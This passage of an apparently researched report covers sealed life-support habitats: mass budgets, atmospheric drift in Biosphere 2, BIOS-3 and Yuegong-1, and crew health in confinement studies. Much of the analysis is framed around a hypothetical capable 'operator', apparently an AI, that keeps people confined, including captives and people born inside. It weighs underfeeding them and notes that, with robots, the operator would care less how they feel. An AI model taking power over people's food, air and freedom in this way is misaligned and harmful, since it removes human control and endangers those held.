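Even without these omissions, ESM is only a rough guide. Jones cites a textbook warning that it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Still, *Equivalent Mass (EM), Life Cycle Mass (LCM), and Mass (M) Metrics Compared* (2004) finds that equivalent mass, plain mass and a mass-based estimate of lifetime cost usually rank technologies similarly. Miyajima's farms are an exception, because for stays of about two to ten years the three-layer farm has a lower plain mass than station-type recycling but a higher ESM.

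### If nothing has to be launched

The conversion factors are mostly irrelevant to an agent on Earth, where it makes little difference whether a power plant weighs 76 or 228 kg per kilowatt. The agent would care more about the fuel or land the plant uses, which ESM doesn't include.

Priorities are quite different when the aim is to save land on Earth rather than equivalent system mass. The single-layer lunar farm uses an average of 37 kW per person, and a solar farm supplying that much at 10 watts per square metre would cover about 3,700 m². Stacking the rice and soybeans on three shelves would save only 43 m² of floor, whereas on the Moon it removes 1.5 tonnes of shell per person. A sunlit farm like Biosphere 2's would be far too bulky to launch, but its roughly 310 m² of crops per person take up much less land than the solar farm.

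ESM may also understate what deliveries would cost such an agent, because it counts the mass of the food and its packaging but not the land, sunlight and labour that produced it. If fields outside the habitat still produce crops, delivering that food would probably cost much less than growing it under lamps. If they don't, someone has to produce the food in another sealed system, and importing it only moves the cost there.

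An agent with its own industry in space would be in an intermediate position, because it could make heavy, simple things from local materials long before it could make everything. Miyajima's design already uses local material by covering the farm with lunar soil. According to the study's equipment list, a shielded growing chamber for six people would weigh 213 tonnes if it came from Earth, compared with 14.7 tonnes for the unshielded shell. The soil saves about 33 tonnes per person, more than twice the ESM of the crops.

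*Mars Seed* (2026) extends this to a 20-tonne, 40 kW system that makes building material on Mars. The system would keep adding living space over ten years, while an equal mass of material shipped from Earth would provide only 810 m². The nuclear power supply makes up a third of the system's mass, or roughly 170 kg per kilowatt. Equipment for gathering and converting local resources makes up another third, and living things and their reactors only about 15%. The design includes spare electrolyser membranes, so the system would still need some complex parts from Earth.

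Development costs would also matter less if an agent built many copies of the same habitat. In a NASA cost model that Jones describes, building two units costs only 50% more than building one. If each further doubling also raised the total cost by 50%, a million units would cost, on average, about 0.3% as much each as a single one. The model comes from space projects that built far fewer units, so the figure shows only how much mass production might save.

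The power, volume and working time that a system needs matter wherever it is, even when their equivalents in kilograms do not. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* examines whether supplies, recycling and the replacement of worn equipment can all support the same population within one limit on power and heat, rather than converting power, volume and working time into a single score. A habitat that fails on any of these requirements cannot make up for it with a low total mass.

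For Miyajima's three-layer farm with current lamps, the needs per person are:

- an average of 16 kW of electricity, or about 28 kW if stacking the crops does not reduce the load on pumps and fans
- 103 m³ of pressurised space
- 57 kg of spare parts a year for the farm
- roughly 110 hours of work a year at 90% automation, or about 1,040 hours without any

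## Why sealed systems drift and what it takes to correct them

Even when every machine works, the air, water and soil in a sealed habitat drift away from their starting composition. People, plants, microbes and building materials take up some substances and release others, and the amounts never match exactly. The time before this becomes dangerous depends on the buffer, the stock that absorbs the difference:

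time available = safe gain or loss ÷ daily imbalance

Earth's air and oceans are so large compared with what living things exchange each day that most imbalances take years or centuries to show. Nelson compares Earth with Biosphere 2, which had far larger buffers than any other sealed habitat with people inside:

| | Earth | Biosphere 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon in living things, per kg of carbon in the air | 1 kg | 100 kg |
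| Carbon in soil, per kg of carbon in the air | 2 kg | 5,000 kg |
| Average stay of carbon dioxide in the air | 3 years | 1–4 days |
| Average stay of water vapour in the air | 9 days | About 4 hours |
| Average stay of water in the ocean | Over 3,000 years | About 3 years |

### Power cuts and crew changes in Yuegong-1

Yuegong-1 had 500 m³ of air, or 125 m³ for each of its four occupants. In the last month of the 370-day run, the researchers cut the power for two, three and four hours. In the dark, the plants stopped absorbing carbon dioxide and began giving it off, as the people did. The carbon dioxide concentration rose by 251 to 312 parts per million (ppm) an hour. At NASA's figure of 1.08 kg per person per day, four people would add about 200 ppm an hour, so plants, insects and microbes probably supplied the rest.

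The cuts began with less than 600 ppm in the air and never took it above 1,800. After the power came back, the level settled within 12 to 24 hours. A longer cut would be more serious. From the run's average of 1,241 ppm, at the faster rate, carbon dioxide would reach 5,000 ppm in:

(5,000 − 1,241) ÷ 312 = 12 hours

At the slower rate it would take 15 hours. NASA's limit for the space station is slightly higher, at about 5,300 ppm. If the rise continued at the same pace, carbon dioxide would reach 3%, enough to cause breathing problems, in four to five days. Oxygen would fall about as fast as carbon dioxide rose, so it would take five to seven days to drop from 21% to 17%.

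Smaller disturbances that lasted longer were harder to correct. The second group of volunteers, who took over on day 60, produced about 10% more carbon dioxide after moderate work than the first. Carbon dioxide levels rose when they arrived and stayed high for about two months. Above 3,000 ppm, the gas slowed the plants' growth, so still more built up. Later the team deliberately stunted the wheat, the largest crop, which caused another long rise.

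Over the whole run, carbon dioxide ranged from 246 to 4,131 ppm and oxygen from 20.1 to 21.5%. The researchers credit the system with adjusting itself, which is fair for the short power cuts, but the team ended the two long rises by changing the hours of light and the rate at which microbes broke down waste.

### Biosphere 2's missing oxygen

Biosphere 2 had 180 times as much air per person as Yuegong-1. Even without plants, the eight people inside would have taken nearly three years to lower its oxygen from 21% to 17% by breathing. But oxygen fell to about 18% in five months and to about 14% by mid-January 1993, 16 months after the doors closed.

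The cause of the oxygen loss was hard to find because carbon dioxide had not risen to match. If respiration had used up the oxygen, the air should have contained 6 or 7% carbon dioxide, but the level never reached 0.5%. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994) still listed several possible explanations after a year, including iron and sulphur in the soil reacting with oxygen.

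Severinghaus and colleagues solved the puzzle in *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2* (1994). They compared the proportions of carbon-12 and carbon-13, two forms of carbon with slightly different masses, in the air, plants and concrete. Microbes in the soil were using the oxygen and releasing carbon dioxide, as expected, but bare concrete inside the building was absorbing the carbon dioxide:

CaO + CO₂ → CaCO₃

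Dempster puts the amount absorbed at about 26 tonnes, spread over 15,800 m² of concrete. Hawkins (2023), who led development of a computer simulation of Biosphere 2, says the soil and concrete were both more active than the designers expected. The concrete hid the oxygen loss, but it also protected the crew, because 6% carbon dioxide would have been far more dangerous than 14% oxygen. Sealing the concrete would not have solved the problem without another way to remove the carbon dioxide.

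The soil could use so much oxygen because it was up to 5 m deep and contained about 540 tonnes of organic carbon, nearly 40 times as much as all the oxygen in the air could have burned. The designers had chosen soil partly because they expected it to make the system more stable, and had laid it that deep to give a forest room to mature.

Oxygen fell by an average of 140 ppm a day, or roughly 25 kg, as much as 30 people use. This was a small difference between two much larger flows. From measurements in early 1995, Engel and Odum calculated that photosynthesis produced 23 g of oxygen per square metre per day and respiration used 25 g. Allen and colleagues report that Odum thought the soil's respiration was gradually declining and would eventually balance photosynthesis, but the closed experiments ended too soon to test this. Yuegong-1, which had no deep soil, showed no comparable loss.

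### Replacing the oxygen

In January 1993, managers outside began pumping in pure oxygen, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. They raised the oxygen level to about 19.5% in just under three weeks, using a calculated total of more than 10 tonnes. The level then fell more slowly, to about 18.3% when the crew came out in September.

The oxygen loss was dangerous, but correcting it would have taken little power. The space station uses 5.7 kWh to make a kilogram of oxygen from water. At that rate, making 25 kg a day would take 6 kW, or about 0.7 kW per person, compared with the roughly 250 kW per person that Biosphere 2 already used. The electrolysers would also need 28 kg of water a day from outside, unless someone found a use for the hydrogen.

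A small leak would have been even cheaper. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, simulated the same oxygen loss in buildings that leaked at different rates. Incoming air makes up more of the loss as the oxygen level falls, so the level eventually settles where:

shortfall in oxygen = daily loss ÷ share of air exchanged daily

If oxygen fell by 140 ppm a day and 1% of the air were exchanged each day, the shortfall would reach 14,000 ppm, or 1.4 percentage points, and oxygen would settle at about 19.5%. With 10% exchanged, the shortfall would be too small to notice easily. Leaks therefore make slow drift harder to study, and Dempster argues that researchers need very tight buildings. But an operator on Earth with breathable air outside could use a leak to correct the drift. Exchanging 1% of Biosphere 2's air each day would take a flow of 75 m³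 an hour, about what a bathroom fan moves.

### Carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide

Carbon dioxide in Biosphere 2 depended closely on light. It rose at night and fell during the day by 500 to 700 ppm, and Nelson and colleagues could see in the record when clouds passed over. It averaged 2,466 ppm in December 1991 and 1,060 ppm in June 1992. In the second winter the daily peak reached 4,200 ppm. To stop the small ocean from becoming too acidic, the crew kept carbon dioxide below 5,000 ppm and added chemicals to the water.

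To get through the winters, the crew stopped composting, disturbed the soil as little as possible and kept the nights cooler, all of which slowed respiration. They also pruned plants that would grow back quickly and stored the cuttings dry so they would not rot. A machine called a precipitator blew air through a spray of sodium hydroxide and added lime, which turned the carbon dioxide into limestone. It could lower the carbon dioxide level by about 100 ppm a day.

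Over the two winters the precipitator removed 4.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a sixth of what the concrete absorbed, and by calculation used about 5.5 tonnes of lime. The designers had planned to heat the resulting limestone in a furnace each summer to recover the lime and return the carbon dioxide to the plants, but the heating elements failed and the cycle was never completed. Too little carbon dioxide can also be a problem. In the project's much smaller test module, plants sometimes lowered it to between 200 and 300 ppm on bright days, which was low enough to slow their growth.

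Biosphere 2 had no way to remove the nitrous oxide that its soil microbes produced. Ultraviolet light destroys the gas high in Earth's atmosphere, but the building's glass blocked over 99% of ultraviolet. Allen and Nelson report that nitrous oxide rose by about 40 ppm a year. Allen and colleagues give 34 ppm a month, ten times as fast, without explaining the difference. Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry*, a textbook chapter, cites a warning that the gas had reached a level that could interfere with vitamin B12 and harm the brain. Even at the slower rate, it would have kept accumulating as long as the building stayed sealed.

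### Lost species and pests

The designers put about 3,000 species into Biosphere 2 and expected to lose some. According to Macmillan's textbook, more than a third of the species died out, including most of the vertebrates and all the pollinating insects. Anagora's *biosphere 2*, a page of notes, quotes the book *Half-Earth Socialism* saying that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species were lost. This figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the textbook.

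These losses did not directly threaten the crew's food, because their main crops were sweet potatoes, grains and bananas, which don't need insect pollinators. The species that thrived caused more trouble. Morning glory vines smothered other plants, including crops, and cockroaches and ants multiplied. The trees grew brittle because there was too little wind to make them strengthen their wood.

The crew spent much of their time correcting these imbalances. They pulled weeds, cut the savannah grass and removed lobsters and large parrotfish from the ocean when other species were struggling. Nelson and colleagues conclude that without this work the system would have lost more of its diversity. After 18 months, the soil in one farm plot had also become too salty, and the rice paddies were losing nitrogen to the air.

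### Metals, microbes and air in BIOS-3

BIOS-3 was far simpler than Biosphere 2, but its composition also drifted. During the four-month second run, nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead in the plants and their nutrient solution rose to 10 to 20 times their starting levels. Tin, titanium and zinc rose two- to fourfold. Salisbury and colleagues trace most of these metals to the building and its equipment:

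- Lead and tin came from solder, especially on a steel net that collected waste water.
- Nickel and chromium came from new, untreated steel.
- A porous water filter and the catalysts that cleaned the air released several metals, including chromium, titanium and zinc.

None of the metals reached a harmful level. Before the third run, the team changed the solder, nets and air cleaner and avoided adding new steel, and the build-up stopped. The fix was simple only because the researchers measured each element regularly and could rebuild the equipment between runs.

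The microbes were harder to control. In the first run, weakened plants carried 10 to 30 times as many as healthy ones, and some species that live on dead matter increased more than a thousandfold. The researchers thought these surges could have stopped the system. For the second run, they treated the plant rooms and air with ultraviolet light before closing the doors. The crew wore gauze masks among the plants and used stored clean linen instead of doing laundry. In the third run, slightly raised air pressure kept outside microbes from entering through leaks. The microbial communities became steadier but never fully stable, and nobody studied the viruses.

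Sealed systems also drift because people and crops exchange gases in slightly different proportions. The BIOS-3 crews breathed out about 0.89 molecules of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they used, because they ate fat and protein as well as carbohydrate. Most crops take up about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they release. Crops that absorbed only the carbon dioxide from a person using 0.85 kg of oxygen a day would therefore return about 90 g less oxygen each day than the person used. With three people in BIOS-3, this shortfall alone would lower oxygen from 21% to 17% in about two months.

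Chufa, the oily sedge grown in the third run, changed the crops' ratio to 0.95 and cut the shortfall by almost half. The mismatch arises when a crew imports some of its food, as every crew in BIOS-3 did. A farm that grew the entire diet and broke down all the waste would not have this problem.

Carbon dioxide in the BIOS-3 living quarters stayed between 1 and 2% during the longest runs. *Modeling of Gas Exchange in the BIOS‑3 Closed Ecosystem* (Saltykov, Barkhatov and colleagues, 2025) points out that plants responding to the extra gas could not have kept it steady, because above about 0.15%, more carbon dioxide no longer speeds up photosynthesis in wheat and vegetables. The paper's computer model reproduces the steady level if the air mixed poorly between the rooms, or if people give off less carbon dioxide when the air contains about 1.5% of it. The level can therefore be steady even when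 the plants have no capacity left to correct a further rise.

BIOS-3 also steadily lost matter in forms it could not reuse, such as the minerals in straw ash, which Salisbury and colleagues call deadlock substances. Soaking straw in water recovers many of these minerals, and acid can extract more from ash or faeces, but that requires a supply of acid. As with MELiSSA's solid waste, replacing some of the losses may take fewer resources than recovering them.

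### Sealed flasks and the value of diversity

The longest-lived sealed ecosystems have had no people in them. In 1968 Clair Folsome at the University of Hawaii began sealing sea water, sand, algae, microbes and air in flasks of 1 to 5 litres. The flasks received only light, and the organisms in some of them were still alive about 30 years later, when Dempster described them in 1999.

Biosphere 2, with thousands of species, was less stable than these flasks. Salisbury and colleagues use the comparison to question whether diversity makes an ecosystem stable. If one species dies out, another may fill its role, but each added species might also multiply unexpectedly. Ecologists' views on whether diversity brings stability depend on the ecosystem and on how they define stability.

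The comparison is not entirely fair, because a flask succeeds if anything in it survives, even when its oxygen falls by half and its most common species dies out. People need oxygen within a narrow range, very little carbon dioxide and a daily supply of particular foods. Folsome's results show that matter can cycle in a sealed system for decades, but they provide little evidence about whether the system would stay fit for humans.

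Diversity helped most in Biosphere 2 where the crew could use it. When mites ruined some crops, the crew planted others. The crew had no such choice with the wild species, some of which became pests. An operator who wants only to keep people alive would probably get more use from a dozen or more crops, with seeds of others in storage, than from a rainforest.

### Who made the corrections

In each of the long runs, people had to intervene to keep the habitat liveable:

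| Habitat | Problem | Correction | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 | Metals in water and plants | New solder, nets and air cleaner | Researchers, between runs |
| BIOS-3 | Surges of microbes | Ultraviolet light, masks, stored linen | Researchers and crew |
| Biosphere 2 | 10% of the air lost in the first four months | Replacement air in December 1991 | Staff outside |
| Biosphere 2 | Falling oxygen | Pure oxygen from January 1993 | Managers outside |
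| Biosphere 2 | High carbon dioxide in winter | Precipitator, pruning, no composting | Crew |
| Biosphere 2 | Weeds, pests and acid sea water | Weeding, culling, added chemicals | Crew |
| Yuegong-1 | High carbon dioxide after disturbances | Changes to lighting and waste treatment | Research team |

The crews did most of the daily work. Outsiders supplied what the crews could not make and redesigned equipment that had caused trouble. Biosphere 2's crew, for example, could slow the rise of carbon dioxide but could not have made 10 tonnes of oxygen.

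Dependence on outsiders also brings risks. During Biosphere 2's second run, after a dispute over who should manage the project, Mark Van Thillo of the first crew helped open five of the doors and break the seals. Those responsible said they feared for the safety of the people inside, according to The New York Times (2019). The second crew stayed until September, but the break-in ended the test of a sealed system more abruptly than any technical fault ended a run in these habitats.

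### Faults that two years could not reveal

No highly closed inhabited system has run for much longer than the two years of Biosphere 2's first run. The runs of Biosphere 2, BIOS-3, Yuegong-1, Shenzhen and CEEF total just under six years. None ended because the habitat could no longer keep people alive, though Biosphere 2's first run might have ended that way without the extra oxygen.

That is too little experience to rule out frequent disasters. If fatal breakdowns happened at random, once every two years on average, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in all these runs combined. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from these runs whether it is low enough for someone to live a whole life inside.

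Some faults are also unlikely to appear early. Dempster lists several that nobody has tested for long enough, including the slow build-up of harmful gases, the loss of species that people depend on, and outbreaks of disease. They could develop in different ways:

- A substance with no outlet builds up steadily, like nitrous oxide in Biosphere 2. If it used up 2% of its safe range each year, researchers might not notice it in two years, but it would reach the limit in 50.
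- A material that has been absorbing something becomes saturated. Once all the exposed concrete in Biosphere 2 had reacted, it would have stopped removing carbon dioxide, and the level in the air could have risen quickly.
- A stock runs out. The BIOS-3 crops and water lost more of several trace elements than the researchers added, which crops could tolerate for months but perhaps not for decades.
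- Living things change. Pests can adapt to whatever controls them, and small populations of animals or crops can become inbred.

### Buffers, automation and an able operator

Larger buffers give people more time to respond, but they don't remove the imbalance. Doubling the air in Yuegong-1 would double the time before a power cut became dangerous. Stored supplies would provide the same extra time in much less space. About 6 kg of oxygen and 10 kg of lime would supply one person's oxygen and absorb their carbon dioxide for a week, although the plants would need light again before then. A large stock can also make matters worse if it reacts with the air, as Biosphere 2's soil did.

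Automation works well for things that sensors can measure and machines can change. In the MELiSSA pilot plant, a controller kept the rats' oxygen close to its target for months by adjusting lamps. Biosphere 2 had about 1,900 measuring points, and its staff noticed the falling oxygen early. They took much longer to work out the cause, which no controller of that time could have done. A controller also couldn't have raised the oxygen level, because the building had no spare source of oxygen.

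An operator more capable than today's engineers could probably diagnose such problems faster and avoid many of them in the design. The known causes of drift were mostly ordinary chemistry and biology: rich soil, bare concrete, lead solder and too little light in winter. The operator could also build many habitats, so that if one failed, its occupants could move to another. By running a hundred of them, the operator would gain more experience in a month than all the crewed runs so far have provided, and would soon find any common random fault.

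Slow faults would take longer to find, and building more habitats would not speed this up, because a process that takes 40 years to cause harm would take 40 years in every habitat. Careful measurement could reveal the trend much sooner, but only for substances and species that someone had thought to measure. Identical habitats would also share any design mistake, so building several different kinds would be safer.

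On a still habitable Earth, the operator could avoid most of these problems by not sealing the habitat tightly. Fresh air would correct the oxygen, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide levels together, and rain or river water would carry away salt. Without a usable environment outside, the operator would have to keep reserves, measure many substances and replace what the system lost. This would probably take little material and energy compared with growing food, but somebody would have to monitor the system for as long as people lived inside.

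## Health, mind and society in confined groups

People in a sealed habitat can become ill, sleep badly or come into conflict even when the air, water and food stay within safe limits. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from simulated space missions, in which volunteers live shut inside a building on Earth for months, usually on stored food. These simulations are of little use for studying recycling, but they let researchers measure health, mood and conflict week by week.

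### Hunger and factions in Biosphere 2

Silverstone and Nelson report that Biosphere 2's first crew lost 10 to 20% of their body weight. The crew's doctor, Roy Walford, who had spent years studying whether eating less slows ageing, monitored their blood. According to the review *The Less We Eat, the Longer We Live*, the crew's blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol and triglycerides (a type of fat) fell. Such changes are usually associated with a lower risk of heart disease and diabetes.

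The crew had no comparison group, and hard physical work may have contributed to the changes. But the review describes a ten-week Dutch trial in which 16 men ate 20% less than usual while eight others ate freely. The men on the restricted diet lost weight and their blood pressure fell, so diet probably explains at least part of the changes Walford saw. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether people can live safely on so little food for decades. Children, pregnant women and frail old people could not safely lose so much weight.

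Growing food uses most of a habitat's electricity, so an operator would have a reason to underfeed people. Providing 2,216 kcal a day, as Biosphere 2's crew ate, instead of the 2,650 kcal in Miyajima's lunar diet would save 0.8 to 0.9 kW per person if the calories came from wheat grown under current lamps.

The crew also split into two groups of four, largely over the project's management. Members of opposing groups avoided each other outside work, though everyone kept doing the jobs the habitat depended on. Hunger and low oxygen may have worsened the tension. Crowding is an unlikely cause, since each person had 125 m² of living quarters.

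### Seventeen months in Mars-500

In the Mars-500 project, six men aged 27 to 38 spent 520 days in connected chambers in Moscow, from June 2010 to November 2011. Russia chose three of them, the European Space Agency two and China one. Basner, Dinges and colleagues recorded the men's movement and light exposure with wrist monitors (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014). Every week the men also took reaction tests and answered questions about their mood, stress and conflicts.

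On average the men stayed well. Their mean depression score was only 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, although it was about twice as high in the second half of the mission as in the first. The average hides large differences between them:

- One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and in more than 10% of the weeks they were mild to moderate.
- Another had lasting trouble falling asleep. He became short of sleep and often did poorly on the reaction tests.
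- Two others began sleeping and waking at altered times in the first few months and never returned to normal during the mission.
- Two showed no disturbed behaviour and reported no distress.

The men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other. The two who felt most stressed and exhausted accounted for 85% of the conflicts. Crews may find it safer to blame controllers than a crewmate they have to eat with every day. An operator who controlled people's food, air and exits should therefore expect much of their anger.

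During the 520-day Mars simulation, the men's activity dropped steeply at first, declined slowly for most of the mission and rose sharply near the end. Basner, Dinges and colleagues describe this prolonged inactivity and the accompanying changes in sleep in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep*. The review *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* cites a finding that the men took longer to fall asleep once confinement began, and still did after they came out.

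Six people are too few to show how common any of these problems would be. The researchers also removed the question about suicidal thoughts from the depression questionnaire out of cultural sensitivity, so the scores could have missed the most dangerous symptom.

### Mood and gut microbes in Yuegong-1

The researchers planned Yuegong-1's 370-day run for 365 days but kept the last group inside for five more, without warning, to see how they would react. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* reports that the crews stayed mentally healthy throughout, though their moods varied a good deal from person to person.

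The same paper compares 103 sets of mood scores with stool samples taken on the same days. Four species of gut bacteria were more common when people felt better, and the bacteria improved the behaviour of stressed rats. The human evidence is weaker because all the samples came from eight people and stress can itself change gut bacteria.

*Temporal dynamics of human gut microbiota revealed by the “Lunar Palace 365”* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 376 stool samples from the same run. Each person's gut bacteria settled into one of several stable mixtures. Covering the windows and cutting the power shifted these mixtures, which were slow to recover. The study did not link the shifts to any illness, so it is unclear whether an operator would need to respond to them.

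The four people in the 180-day Shenzhen test had no significant medical or psychological problems, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. Their average weight fell from 64 to 61 kg. One man lost about 15% of his lean mass and body water, twice as much as the others.

### NASA's year-long simulations

NASA's CHAPEA project (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog) has twice kept four volunteers in a mock Mars base in Houston for 378 days. The second crew entered on 19 October 2025 and left on 31 October 2026. They had no windows and could not call family or friends in real time (Loggins 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*). Each message took 13 to 22 minutes to arrive, as it would from Mars.

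In NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), a podcast with recordings from inside the habitat, the crew describe timed showers, a weekly water ration and a schedule that ran from 6 am to 10 pm. Each person had a small private room. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, found it hard to separate work from the rest of life because the crew often helped each other with tasks until late in the evening. James Spicer, the flight engineer, mentioned machines that played the sound of leaves or waves to cover the constant noise of fans and beeps.

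After leaving NASA's second yearlong Mars simulation, the crew said that psychological strain would be a greater challenge on Mars than repairs, as Whitt (2026) reports in *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test*. They also said they had had little personal time. These are first impressions, and NASA had not said when it would publish the results, according to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026).

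The results could help estimate the minimum cost of food. NASA restricted the crews' diet partly to learn how much weight people can lose before their health and work suffer. It ran a second mission to check whether its findings from the first crew would hold for another.

### Antarctic winters and larger samples

Antarctic winter crews are closer to captivity than volunteers in a simulation, because for months they can't easily leave. *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion in an antarctic space* lists their common complaints, known as winter-over syndrome, which include poor sleep, headaches, low mood and loss of motivation. Cold, danger and months of darkness probably cause some of these complaints, and a habitat could avoid all three.

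*Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments (APEX) Standardized Suite* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with combined results from 121 people in 40 teams, including astronauts who spent 150 to 350 days in space and volunteers who spent 45 to 240 days confined on Earth. None had clinically elevated depression. Positive feelings declined over time, while stress and negative feelings depended more on the person and on particular events.

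Even 121 people are too few to rule out a serious problem over a lifetime. If one person in 40 became clinically depressed during such a stay, there would still be about a 5% chance of no cases among 121. At a rate of one in 40 per year, about 70% of people would become depressed within 50 years. *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* (Dev, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) finds that such problems are fairly rare on space missions of up to six months but probably become more likely on longer ones.

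### Room and privacy

In 2013 NASA asked a group of experts how much room a crew would need on a mission of up to 912 days. Their answer, in NASA's *Minimum Acceptable Net Habitable Volume for Long-Duration Exploration Missions*, was 25 m³ of usable space per person, excluding equipment and stores. The figure is a judgement based on experience with confined crews, since nobody has run an experiment that kept similar groups in habitats of different sizes for years.

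The crews described so far had at least roughly this much space:

| | Floor area per person (m²) | Volume per person (m³) | Space counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA experts' minimum | 10, with a 2.5 m ceiling | 25 | Usable space only |
| BIOS-3, crew of three | 10.5 | 26 | Living compartment |
| Yuegong-1 | 10.5 | 26 | Living cabin, including rooms for insects and waste |
| Mars-500 | – | 92 | Whole facility |
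| CHAPEA | 40 | – | Whole habitat |
| Biosphere 2 | 125 | 1,375 | Living quarters |

Crews with more room were not reliably happier. Biosphere 2's crew had by far the most space and still split into factions, while Yuegong-1's crews stayed mentally healthy in a cabin that *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* lists as 14 by 3 m. But Yuegong-1's crews could also walk among the crops, and the crews differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that room is unimportant.

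A habitat's layout may matter as much as its size. *The Behavioral Biology of Teams* describes privacy as control over how much of oneself to share with others, and recommends that each crew member on a long mission have a private space. Yuegong-1's cabin had four private bedrooms, which require walls and doors but hardly any extra land.

Living space takes up much less land than food production. Each person needs at least 10 m² of living space, compared with 40 to 80 m² of lamp-lit crops and roughly 500 m² of solar farm to power the lamps for their wheat. Giving each person 40 m² to live in, as in CHAPEA, would add only 30 m².

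### Light, exercise, washing and contact

During SIRIUS-19, a four-month simulation in Moscow, the lights provided at least 400 lux (lumens per square metre) from 7 am to 11 pm, according to *Sleep structure and autonomic nervous system state during four months of isolation*. If lamps produce 120 lumens per watt and two thirds of the light is useful, lighting 40 m² to this level would take 200 watts while the lamps are on, or 133 watts averaged over the day. Lighting 10 m² would take a quarter as much.

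People who work among crops would get much brighter light from the lamps the crops already need. White lamps that give crops 300 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, the low end of the range in one of Yuegong-1's plant cabins, provide about 20,000 lux.

Exercise can require more power than lighting because people who exercise need more food. An hour a day at 400 watts of metabolic power, instead of 100, burns about 260 kcal more. If growing a full plant diet of 2,438 kcal a day takes 5 kW, growing the extra food would take roughly 530 watts. The exercise itself needs no electricity if people walk, lift weights or work on the farm. Keeping people inactive would save power but harm their health.

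Washing takes little power in a habitat with a farm. NASA's allowance for showers, dishes and laundry on the planned Space Station Freedom was 23 kg of water per person per day, and warming that much water by 25°C takes 28 watts. Distilling it without heat recovery would take about 660 watts. A farm could avoid most of the distillation by using the waste water on its crops, as long as the soap did not harm them. The crops already give off far more than 23 kg of water vapour per person per day.

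Contact with people elsewhere takes even less power. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress in spaceflight* covers 64 volunteers, 52 of whom spent 45 days in a NASA habitat where they could talk privately once a week with their families, a doctor and a psychologist. A computer that draws 50 watts for 12 hours a day would allow much more contact, along with books, films and lessons.

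| Need | Average power per person (watts) |
|---|---|
| Lighting for 10–40 m² | 33–133 |
| Extra food for an hour's exercise | 530 |
| Hot water | 28 |
| Computer and communications | 25 |
| **Total** | **About 620–720** |

The total is about an eighth of the 5 kW needed to light a person's crops, and most of it is also for food. It excludes heating and cooling, which depend on climate and insulation. For comparison, an average American home uses about 0.5 kW of electricity per resident for all purposes, although many homes also burn gas for heat.

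### Medical care

Confined crews have usually dealt with serious injuries by sending the patient out. One of Biosphere 2's first crew left for a few hours to have surgery on a finger she had caught in a threshing machine. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* reports that one of the six crew members in SIRIUS-21, a 254-day simulation in Moscow, was injured and left early. A patient has also been evacuated from the space station, as described earlier.

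People who could never leave would need surgery, dentistry, maternity care and treatment for the diseases of old age inside the habitat. None of these studies measured the resources this care would require. It would probably take little energy or land, but it would need skilled staff or capable machines, and hundreds of drugs that a small habitat could not make. Several habitats could share a clinic and its supplies, which would greatly reduce the resources needed per person.

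### People who cannot leave

Every crew described here consisted of healthy adults who had agreed to take part. CHAPEA's second crew went through more than a year of selection. The Mars-500 crew received payment and could quit at any time. Nobody was born, brought up or grew old in any of these habitats. Some of the differences make confinement look easier than it would be for people held for life, and others make it look harder:

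| Condition in the studies | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Researchers screened the volunteers | Harm looks too small |
| The volunteers agreed to take part and could leave | Harm looks too small |
| The volunteers knew roughly when they would get out | Harm looks too small |
| The work had a purpose they believed in | Harm looks too small |
| They lived apart from partners, children and old friends | Harm looks too large, if captives could stay together |
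| Researchers deliberately imposed heavy schedules, rationing or delayed messages | Harm looks too large |
| Stays lasted two years at most | Unclear, since people may adapt or wear down |

The lack of choice probably matters most. Volunteers who feel trapped can remember why they agreed to come and, as a last resort, can walk out. The rise in activity near the end of Mars-500 suggests that a known release date also helps, although the crew may also have been busy preparing to leave.

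Prisons provide evidence about people who did not choose confinement. In many countries, suicide is several times as common among prisoners as in the general population. Confinement can't be the only cause, because many prisoners arrive with mental illness or addiction, and prisons are often crowded and violent. Studies of people serving very long sentences have often found that the first years are the hardest and that many later build routines that make life bearable. But most of these prisoners still have visits, letters and some hope of release. Self-harm is especially common among prisoners in solitary confinement, so an operator who wanted to keep people alive should not house them alone.

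Most adults held against their will would therefore probably survive, but depression, violence and suicide would likely be more common than the volunteers' records suggest. Those records are even less useful for predicting the lives of people born inside. They might not miss a world they had never seen, but they would need playmates, teachers and eventually a choice of partners, which a crew of four or eight could not provide.

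### Survival and an acceptable life

To survive, people need air, water, food, a tolerable temperature and enough medical care to prevent early death. Their mental health also needs some attention, because desperate people may refuse to eat, attack each other or neglect the farm. In a habitat without much automation, each person does 20 hours of farm work a week, so the habitat depends on their willingness to cooperate. An operator with enough robots would not need their help, and so would have less practical reason to care how they felt.

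An acceptable life would also require privacy, daylight or a close substitute, varied food, useful work, company and contact with the wider world. By the estimates above, most of this would take a few tens of square metres and less than 1 kW per person. An operator that already supplied several kilowatts to grow each person's food could therefore provide much better conditions with perhaps 10 to 20% more electricity.

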